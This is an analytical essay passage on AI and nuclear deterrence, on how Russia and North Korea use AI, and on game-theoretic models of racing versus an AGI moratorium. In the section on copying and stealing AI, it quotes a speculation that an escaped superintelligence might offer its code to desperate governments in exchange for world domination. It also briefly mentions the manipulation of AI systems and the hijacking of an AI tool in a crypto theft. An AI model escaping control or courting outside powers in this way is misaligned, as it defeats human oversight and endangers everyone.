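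A country that filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence system would give its rivals years of warning, but one that used better AI to analyse the intelligence it was already collecting might give none. A rival would then not know that its launchers had become easier to find, so it would not move them. Because this requires no exotic technology, it is one of the more plausible ways a sudden advance in AI could weaken a deterrent.

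A very fast transition to superintelligence would widen such windows. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that such a transition could change their conclusion, and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they think it improbable. They expect some things would still slow a state down, since armed forces would have to test new systems and revise their plans, and a president would have to trust an AI system to locate every Chinese missile.

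### Why belief matters apart from fact

A state may believe that its nuclear deterrent is about to fail even when it is sound. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) presents the problem as a dilemma. If deterrence survives AGI, winning the race will not let anyone rule the world, but if it does not, states that see it failing will take dangerous steps to save it.

A frightened government might race to build AGI itself, hoping to find countermeasures in time, or it might expand its arsenal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a state that fears for its missiles to build more warheads, move its launchers faster and let junior officers decide to fire if they lose contact with their superiors. These steps all make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accidental launch more likely. Some weaker nuclear states might automate the decision to fire. Winter-Levy and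 Lalwani worry most about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

Brundage warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state that thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon considers a planned attack unlikely, because the same uncertainties that protect the victim would deter the attacker. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch.

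A state whose nuclear forces are at risk could also bargain. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that new sensors and data analysis may expose submarines and mobile missiles to detection. One response it suggests is negotiating to keep each side's retaliatory forces viable. Such a deal is attractive when both sides expect to become vulnerable, but much less attractive to a country that thinks only its rival will.

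A government's choice among these depends partly on what it hears about AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a great deal of hype in claims about the subject, especially from people in the AI industry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes beliefs about technological progress from the progress itself, because both affect how much risk countries will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces. A government that overrates its rival's AI may rush its own unreliable system into service. Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask American officials to be careful about announcing a race for a decisive weapon, because the announcement alone could start a costly and dangerous nuclear competition.

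### What a moratorium would do to this fear

An effective moratorium would remove the possibility of a sudden leap to superintelligence, which is the case the sceptics find hardest to answer. Of the two speeds Winter-Levy compares, it would slow AI development but not the nuclear powers' efforts to adapt. Quieter submarines and new launchers take years to design and build, so a halt of even five or ten years would give every nuclear power time to fix the weaknesses that AI had already exposed.

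A moratorium on AGI would leave much of the fear about nuclear deterrents in place. AI that sorts satellite images need not be AGI, and a treaty such as MIRI's, which allows continued work on systems for specific tasks, might permit it unless the parties added a ban. Ordinary work on sensors, missile defence and hacking would also continue, as would the use of existing AI in nuclear command. Governments have offered assurances that people will stay in control of launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle insufficient because there are no agreed definitions or means of enforcing it. A state worried about its deterrent would want separate agreements on these matters, even if it signed one on AGI.

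A nuclear power's trust in a moratorium would depend on whether it believed its weapons would still deter a rival that had AGI. If Fearon is right, it could survive discovering that a rival had secretly built AGI, so it could accept imperfect inspections. A government that thinks superintelligence would make its deterrent useless will demand near certainty that others are complying, or keep a secret programme of its own. The sceptics' case therefore makes a halt look less necessary, at least as protection against conquest, but also makes it easier to keep.

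Before any treaty exists, governments can usefully make their submarines and mobile missiles harder to find. This would not make a later halt harder to inspect, whereas hiding data centres, as Mazarr proposes, would.

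## What AI offers to Russia, North Korea and other weaker or hostile states

Russia and North Korea have little chance of building AGI first, but they can use AI that others build. A weaker nuclear state might want AI to protect its missiles from a better-equipped enemy, to make up for weak conventional forces, or to steal money and gain leverage by hacking. Theft needs the least advanced AI and has the best evidence behind it. Such governments care most about protecting their missiles, but AI seems to endanger those missiles more than it protects them, because the richer side can usually afford more sensors and better analysis.

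### Russia and the fear of dependence

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still presented this as his outlook in July 2026. On 26 November 2026, at a Moscow conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber, Putin recalled the remark and said that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to Anadolu Agency's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. His reason was that a country must also get people and autonomous systems to work together, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). Russia is behind in AI, which gives Putin a motive to play down the value of being first, so the speech is weak evidence of what Russian officials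 believe.

Putin was more specific about dependence on other countries. He said that Russia must not let someone abroad stop everything working by pressing a button, as Kommersant's *Путин* (2026) reports. He thought it just as dangerous that foreigners might secretly use the software for their own ends, and he reminded the audience of the foreign companies that had pulled out of Russia and left its factories in difficulty. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people. At the same conference a year earlier, he had said that language models could sway the views of entire nations, according to *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025).

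Russia's AI programme looks more like an effort to avoid dependence on other countries than a race to AGI, and a government can fear such dependence without expecting AGI at all. In April 2026 Putin asked for domestic models that were globally competitive and had "a maximal level of sovereignty". Russian companies would carry out the full cycle of development so that Russian engineers controlled every parameter, according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. In November he still spoke of gaining a leading position, according to 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, but he made modest requests. He wanted institutions to digitise reliable data for training, phones to offer Russian models as an option, and laboratories to use more AI in research. A new law also puts domestic models under state control, and Russia hopes to sell this approach to other countries,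 according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

The security services are closely involved in Russia's AI policy. Meduza (2026) reported that the presidential AI commission Putin created in February 2026 includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service, and that its tasks include countering "key risks and threats" from AI. The Security Council discussed AI for defence in December 2025, according to OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025). Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* reports that Putin had also named AI as a priority in a meeting on the state armament programme, which was to draw on the war in Ukraine and cut the cost of weapons.

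Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, used a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia chip to find targets by itself. Such a drone helps an army that is short of trained operators or whose enemy jams its radio links. It needs only a small model that recognises vehicles, so an army can make up for some conventional weakness without anything close to AGI.

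Russia's capacity to develop AI is seriously limited. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026) counted 38 Russian AI companies in August 2026 and described an industry that relies on state-backed money and has lost people and suppliers since the invasion of Ukraine. In February, Институт развития информационного общества (2026), a Russian institute, wrote that many regions had to rent space in data centres. Anadolu Agency reports that Putin listed rising model costs and shortages of electricity and labour as problems, and warned that investments in AI might never pay off commercially. He wants new nuclear power stations to supply the data centres, but the stations take years to build.

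### North Korea and the money

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The FBI had blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

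It is unclear how much AI contributed to the theft. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool was one of Binance's own. He argued that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the rest of the theft did not need AI.

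Segal is probably right about this theft, and the Bybit case supports him, since the group could already steal more than a billion dollars at a time. But if he is right, North Korea can profit from AI without having good AI of its own. Every company that gives an AI tool access to its systems gives hackers another way in. North Korea also uses other people's models to do paid work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, jobs that many of them could not have done without it.

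The proceeds could in theory pay for a large AI programme, since $6.3 billion would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 2025 prices. But nobody can legally sell those chips to North Korea, and thieves seldom convert all their stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money. The chips alone would also draw about 140 megawatts, in a country with chronic power shortages. North Korea's main obstacles are therefore hardware, electricity and skilled people, which are harder to obtain through theft than cash is.

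Kim Jong Un also wants AI for his army. State media reported in March 2025 that he had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and said that unmanned weapons and AI should come first in modernising the armed forces. The reports are good evidence that he wants these weapons, but they are partly advertising, so they don't reliably show how well the drones work.

### Copying, stealing and borrowing

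The easiest way for a weaker state to get advanced AI is to download it. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, topped an index of open-weight models on 3 December. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous version's 33 per cent. A government with a few skilled engineers could train some of the missing knowledge back in.

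Open-weight models are useful for theft and harassment even when they are some months behind the best models. The lag hardly matters to someone robbing a cryptocurrency exchange, because most of the world's software is more than a few months old. It would matter much more if a rival were close to superintelligence, because open-weight models offer little protection against a sudden breakthrough.

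Open-source models only partly solve Russia's problem of relying on foreign AI. Nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on Russian computers, but it still carries the values of the people who trained it and may contain hidden behaviour. This helps explain why Russian officials, according to Институт развития информационного общества, want to decide which fields may use open-source models and which need sovereign ones.

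Stealing an unreleased model would bring a state closer to the frontier. Running a copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it, which makes theft especially attractive to countries with few chips. But the state would fall behind again unless it could steal the next model.

An escaped AI might even offer itself to such states. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined a superintelligence sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments "who have little to lose and a lot to gain", with a promise of world domination. This is speculation, but it identifies a weakness in any plan to contain a dangerous system, because a desperate government might accept help that a secure one would refuse.

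States can also rent AI under a false name, as the Iran-linked users of Claude seem to have done, or get hardware from an ally. A company can close a suspicious account, so a state that rents AI can be cut off, which is what Putin fears. Help from an ally is safer but still makes a state dependent. China has too few advanced chips for its own companies, and Beijing may not want Moscow or Pyongyang to have powerful AI that it cannot influence. Small parts do get through, such as the Chinese computer in the V2U, but supplying enough chips to train a leading model would be a much bigger decision.

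AI may also spread weapons that can be made without advanced industry. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons and undermine other societies. It could give the same help to a hostile government that has no nuclear weapons. North Korea would gain less because it can already threaten mass destruction. It would also be exposed to attack by groups that no threat of retaliation could deter.

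### The dead hand

AI might help a weaker state to hide its missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. But a government that still expected to lose its missiles or its leaders in a surprise attack might automate retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent.

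The Soviet Union put this system, called Perimeter, into service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership could activate it during a crisis. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with their commanders, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the officers would fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without people but rejected it, so Perimeter is a precedent for automating nearly everything except the final decision to launch.

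Such a system can make a crisis safer. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because waiting no longer risks losing the arsenal. But one false launch would outweigh many years of this benefit. Suppose four countries automated the decision to retaliate, and each system had a one in a thousand chance of firing by mistake each year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 11 per cent.

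An AI that made the final decision would have problems that Perimeter's officers did not. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might miss things people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate even today's most advanced systems. They cite the political scientist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Manipulation is a particular danger for a country that automates because it is behind. It would be trusting its survival to the weaker AI, and the rival it feared would be best able to manipulate that AI.

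North Korea may not need AI to retaliate after losing its leaders. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of those forces. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow orders given in advance. Either way, an attacker that used AI to find and kill the leadership could not count on preventing retaliation. Pakistan could also be tempted to make retaliation automatic if India gained a clear lead in AI, since missiles between the two countries would arrive within minutes.

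Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep that promise. In his November speech, Putin proposed limits on what AI agents may do without human involvement, according to 栾. But he was discussing the safe use of AI in general, and a rule for civilian software would not restrain Russia's missile forces.

### What a halt would change for states that are behind

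A moratorium would help a weaker nuclear state most by protecting its deterrent, because no rival could suddenly build a superintelligence able to disarm it. Russia and North Korea therefore have a good reason to want the United States and China to stop, whether or not they would stop too. Putin said that he, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed threats from AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but does not mention AI.

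A halt would do much less to limit drones and theft. Downloaded models would still work, and a treaty on general-purpose AI would not cover a drone that recognises vehicles. Hackers would no longer get a better free model every few months, so defenders would eventually have time to fix the flaws that existing models can find. North Korea would lose some future income, but the groups that robbed Bybit and Binance could continue stealing.

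A moratorium might worsen Russia's fear of dependence. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Russia would need American and Chinese approval to train even a modest new model and could not train a leading one at all, which is nearly the opposite of the sovereignty Putin asked for. Russia would also have no guarantee of the council seat that MIRI's earlier version gave it. To join, Russia would probably need a real share in decisions, or at least a guarantee that nobody can cut off the models it already uses.

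A moratorium could also make a secret programme more rewarding. Suppose the leading countries are at level 30 on some scale of AI ability and gain two levels a year, while a weaker state is at level 20 and gains one. Without a moratorium, the weaker state falls further behind every year. If the leaders stop at 30, it could pass them after 11 years of secret work, or after three if it started from a downloaded or stolen model at level 28.

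Being one level ahead might bring little benefit, and the other countries could resume development if they found out. A state with few chips might also progress far more slowly than this. But some forbidden work would need very little hardware. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s without inspection, and training on those chips would exceed the draft's limit on further training of older models in about ten weeks. That much training would not produce a superintelligence, but it might restore the hacking skills that a developer had tried to remove from a model.

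A weak state that got close to superintelligence could be more dangerous than a strong one. It would have fewer researchers to keep the system under control, and a government that feared for its survival might accept risks that the United States or China would not. The models already available when a halt begins therefore matter as much as the number of chips a weak state has. Each powerful open-weight model that companies release before then would leave North Korea, and everyone else, with less work to do in secret.

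## What game theory says about racing and pausing

Aschenbrenner expects a government to gain by racing even when its rival has stopped, which would make a moratorium hard to keep. Katzke and Futerman expect the government to stop too once it trusts its rival, in which case a moratorium could hold. These are different games in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

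### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and country 1's rank comes first in each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma, the ranks look like this:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
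| Country 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing "dominates" holding back, meaning that country 1 does better by racing whatever country 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if country 2 holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if country 2 races. The same is true for country 2, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

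A coordination game differs in one respect, which is that each country likes mutual restraint best:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Country 1 races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country now wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so, but still wants to race if it expects the other to race. The game has two equilibria, outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The countries may end up in the worse one, where both race, even if neither wants to dominate the other. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a game of this kind.

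### How carelessly countries race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

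More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. If skill can matter as much as skipping every precaution, and no team knows its own skill or its rivals', two bitterly opposed teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five face an 80 per cent chance. With half as much enmity, the chance falls to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

Knowledge can also add to the danger. If each of the two bitter enemies learns how skilled it is, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the danger comes from close races.

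*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead does not always decide who wins. Races are usually more dangerous when it does. When countries can see each other's progress, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners to get ahead if they are level. Openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

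The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

Under Kreps's proposal, governments would speed up AI development while following one another's progress. This openness might calm them early on, but it might make them more reckless near the end of the race if two countries found they were almost level and neither had agreed to stop.

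Neither of these models gives a country the choice of staying out of the race. They ask how carelessly it will run.

### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives a smaller payoff, B, from using AGI once it exists.

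If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both lose c, which represents everything that might go wrong because of haste, including loss of control, new weapons in the wrong hands and war between great powers.

Suppose first that country 2 is careful. If country 1 is careful too, it can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it races, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that racing is better when

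(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in country 1's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. The right side is the loss from the added danger.

Now suppose that country 2 races. Both countries will incur c whatever country 1 does, so c does not affect country 1's choice. Racing raises country 1's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. A country that expects its rival to race should therefore race, however bad the catastrophe would be.

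Take a prize of A = 100, a second place worth B = 20, and x = 0.2. The threshold is 0.3 × 80 = 24. These are country 1's payoffs when the cost is below that threshold and when it is above:

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Careful | 74 | 44 |
| Careful | Races | 26 | −4 |
| Races | Races | 50 | 20 |

With c = 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival is careful (74 instead of 60) or races (50 instead of 26). With c = 40, they are in a coordination game. Each does better by being careful if its rival is careful (60 instead of 44), but by racing if its rival races (20 instead of −4). Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games, so convincing governments that AI is dangerous makes restraint possible but not certain.

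How much a country must trust its rival before restraint makes sense depends on c. When c = 40, being careful gains a country 16 if its rival is careful and loses it 24 if its rival races, so it should be careful only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the rival will be too. In general, the required confidence is the threshold divided by c, or 24/c here. A government that put c at 100 would need to be only 24 per cent sure, and one that put it at 25 would need to be 96 per cent sure.

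Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same costs and benefits. If the countries disagree, the less worried one decides the outcome. Suppose either Washington or Beijing puts the cost at 40 and the other puts it at 10. The government with the lower estimate will race in any case, and the other, knowing this, will race too.

The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. If Fearon and the other sceptics are right that nuclear weapons protect the country that comes second, B might be 80 instead of 20. The threshold would then fall from 24 to 6, so a cost of 10 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

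### Playing more than once

Governments can change their minds every year, and a second version of the RAND model reflects this. The countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and in the meantime they earn profits from less advanced AI.

Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. A country with a careful rival will stay careful if its interim profit is higher than it would be from racing alone by more than

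((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

With c = 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, careful development must earn about 1.6 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50 per cent, the required difference rises to 14, because there will be fewer rounds in which to collect the profits.

Careful development might earn more, since rushed products fail and crash programmes are expensive. But faster development might bring in more customers, as the White House expects, and that could lead even frightened governments to abandon restraint. With c = 40 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, they would again be tempted to race if racing earned more than about 1.8 extra per round.

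Countries can do better if they respond to what the other did last time. Abraham and colleagues consider a harsh rule called a grim trigger, under which both are careful until one races, and then both race for good. If interim profits are the same at either pace, this threat works when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that races first gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. Once the other responds, both race and neither can avoid the cost c. With c = 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, the advantage is worth 2.4, so the threat of a response deters racing, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 per cent, the advantage is worth 12 and the threat fails. Countries can therefore restrain each other more easily when AGI is still some way off.

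Interim profits can also undo this. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, the countries can expect nine rounds of profits before it arrives. If racing earned each of them just 1 more per round, the extra 9 would nearly cancel the loss of 10 that the threat of a permanent race relies on. A country would then gain 2.4 by starting the race and lose only 1 from the permanent race that followed.

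A "round" in this model is in effect the time a country needs to notice that a rival is racing and respond. If that takes a year instead of a month, AGI is more likely to arrive before the response, so the threat is weaker.

### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the end of a race, when two countries are ready to deploy AGI and each expects the other to deploy it. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, because both countries suffer it whoever deploys first.

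Suppose that AGI is worth 50 to the country that deploys it and nothing to the other, that deployment costs 10, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −400 to each country. The country that goes first can expect 40 − 80 − 10 = −50, and the country that waits can expect −80. Both can expect to lose, but going first is better by 30 than letting the rival go first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected payoffs would be −770 and −800, and the difference would still be 30. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries deploy AGI at an expected loss, and shows that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

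Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a government thinks its rival is more careless and has a 30 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, letting the rival go first is worth −120, and the advantage of going first grows from 30 to 70. A worse catastrophe makes the advantage larger, so the governments that worry most about AI and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to hurry.

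Tan's argument depends on someone deploying at that moment. If neither side did, both would get zero, which is better than −50 or −80. A moratorium is an attempt to add that option. The model therefore shows how hard it would be to arrange a moratorium at the last minute, but it doesn't show that one could never work.

Tan suggests sharing the prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause. In the example above, if the second country were guaranteed 40 per cent of the benefits, going first would be worth −66 and waiting −64, so there would be no reason to go first. The promise would have to be believable, though, as would Aschenbrenner's offer to China.

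Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady rate. A clear leader can therefore reduce the danger by stopping, at least until the laggard catches up. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. The players in the model are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

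The two models differ on whether a country can make the world safer by stopping alone. If two countries are equally advanced and one stops, the other continues and the danger barely changes, as Tan assumes. If one country is well ahead, its stopping might delay the danger by months or years. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

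### Four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to want a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If the superintelligence stays under control, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. If control is lost, both states get −C.

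A state that pauses and still wins faces no risk of catastrophe. A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85. Racing also adds 0.15 to the state's speed. The parameter σ determines how much luck matters. When σ is small, the state with a slight lead nearly always wins.

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by k = e^((1 − s)/σ), which is about 4.48 when σ = 0.1. If the two states are level, so that their odds would otherwise be even, the one that races wins about 82 per cent of the time.

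Consider a state whose rival is pausing. If it races, then each time it wins it has a 1 − s chance of turning a win worth 1 into a catastrophe worth −C. That costs it (1 − s)(1 + C) per win. Against this, it owes a share of its wins to racing. Let L be its chance of losing when both do the same thing. The share is then L(1 − 1/k), and each of those wins is worth W more than a loss. So it should pause when

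(1 − s)(1 + C) > W × L(1 − 1/k)

Now suppose that the rival is racing. For every win that the state keeps when it pauses, it gives up L(k − 1) others, each worth sW on average. It should pause anyway when

(1 − s)(1 + C) > sW × L(k − 1)

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first condition holds when C is above about 1.59, and the second when C is above about 8.86. The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, since the racing rival usually wins.

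For evenly matched states, these thresholds create three zones, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In Preemption, the lowest zone, both states race. In Trust, the middle zone, they are in a coordination game, and each will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, the highest zone, each pauses whatever the other does.

| Level states | Both race | Pause only with trust | Pause regardless |
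|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |

Both thresholds are lower when the prize is smaller or when luck plays a larger part in deciding who wins. The last row fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that countries take fewer risks when cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

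The fourth outcome, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. Pausing reduces the leader's speed by 0.15, so it remains slightly ahead of a racing laggard and still wins about 62 per cent of the time. The leader pauses because the second condition now holds for it at any C above about 1.35. The laggard would pause only if C were above about 3.56. At C = 2 it races, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

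A lead can therefore make a moratorium harder or easier to achieve, depending on C. At C = 2, two evenly matched states could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but a leader and a laggard could not. When C is above 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard follows, so they don't need to trust each other. Evenly matched states would still need trust until C reached 8.86.

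The laggard's behaviour also depends on how the model treats risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### What the 15 per cent means

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. But in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues also cite, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction. An earlier survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Roussel and colleagues chose a number between these estimates that covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

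This is a reasonable assumption, but the surveys asked how dangerous advanced AI would be overall. In the model, pausing removes the danger completely, so the 15 per cent has to be the additional risk from racing. If careful development would also be dangerous, that additional risk could be much smaller, even if the surveys are right.

The model also uses the same 15 per cent for the speed gained by racing, so changing the risk changes the speed too. The thresholds for level states become about 2.93 and 5.16 if the risk is 5 per cent, and about 0.58 and 21.3 if it is 30 per cent. Greater danger makes an agreement to pause easier to reach, but it makes pausing alone far less attractive because a racing rival becomes so much faster. That second effect depends on the model's link between safety and speed, and there is little reason to expect the link to be so exact.

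The thresholds still help show what governments must believe. A C of 8.86 means that losing control would be about nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A government that expected human extinction might put C in the hundreds. If such a government keeps racing, it probably thinks the chance of catastrophe is much lower than 15 per cent, or that its own project is safer than the rest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the same model, infers from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk.

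### What a moratorium would change

A pause does not stop AGI in either the RAND model or Roussel and colleagues' model. In the RAND model, a careful country develops AGI more slowly, and exactly one country always gets it. In the other model, when two states both pause, one still wins and the other loses, and the winner's superintelligence is perfectly safe. Both models are therefore about slowing down and taking care, whereas a real moratorium would leave both states without AGI for as long as it lasted.

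Suppose we change the RAND example so that each country values a world without AGI at 50, a little less than the 60 it expects from careful competition. Under a complete halt, a country that cheats without being noticed is sure to come first. With c = 40, it gets 100 − 40 = 60, more than the 50 it would get by complying. If the other country notices in time, both race and the cheat gets 20. The halt therefore holds if the chance of being noticed in time is above 25 per cent.

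With c = 10, a country that cheats successfully gets 90. If the other country notices, the cheater gets 50, which is no worse than it would get by keeping to the halt. The threat of resuming the race would then never be enough to deter cheating, and the treaty would need sanctions or some other punishment.

A moratorium would affect the other quantities in the models too, and not all in the same direction.

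| Quantity | Effect of a moratorium | Incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning over losing (A − B, or W) | Could grow for a cheat, whose rivals have all stopped; shrinks if the treaty shares AI's benefits | Up, or down with sharing |
| Careful side's chance of winning (x) | Rises if others notice cheating early; otherwise falls | Down with good inspections, otherwise up |
| Cost of catastrophe (c, or C) | Unchanged at first; falls if researchers learn to control AI | Unchanged, then possibly up |
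| Chance that AGI arrives before a rival can respond (1 − p) | Falls if the halt begins early | Down |
| Interim profit from racing | Falls, because nobody can openly sell a forbidden model | Down |

Inspections may have the largest effect. In the RAND example, a careful country had a 20 per cent chance of coming first against a racing rival. If poor inspections let the rival get far ahead, that chance might fall to 5 per cent, and the threshold would rise from 24 to 36. If good inspections let the careful country catch up, the chance might be 45 per cent and the threshold only 4. A cost of 10 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even if neither government changed its mind about how dangerous AI is.

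The advantage of early detection may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause while compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a paused leader, because it has been getting about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. As compute grows, a secret programme could close the same gap faster, and after two years the follower would need less than six months.

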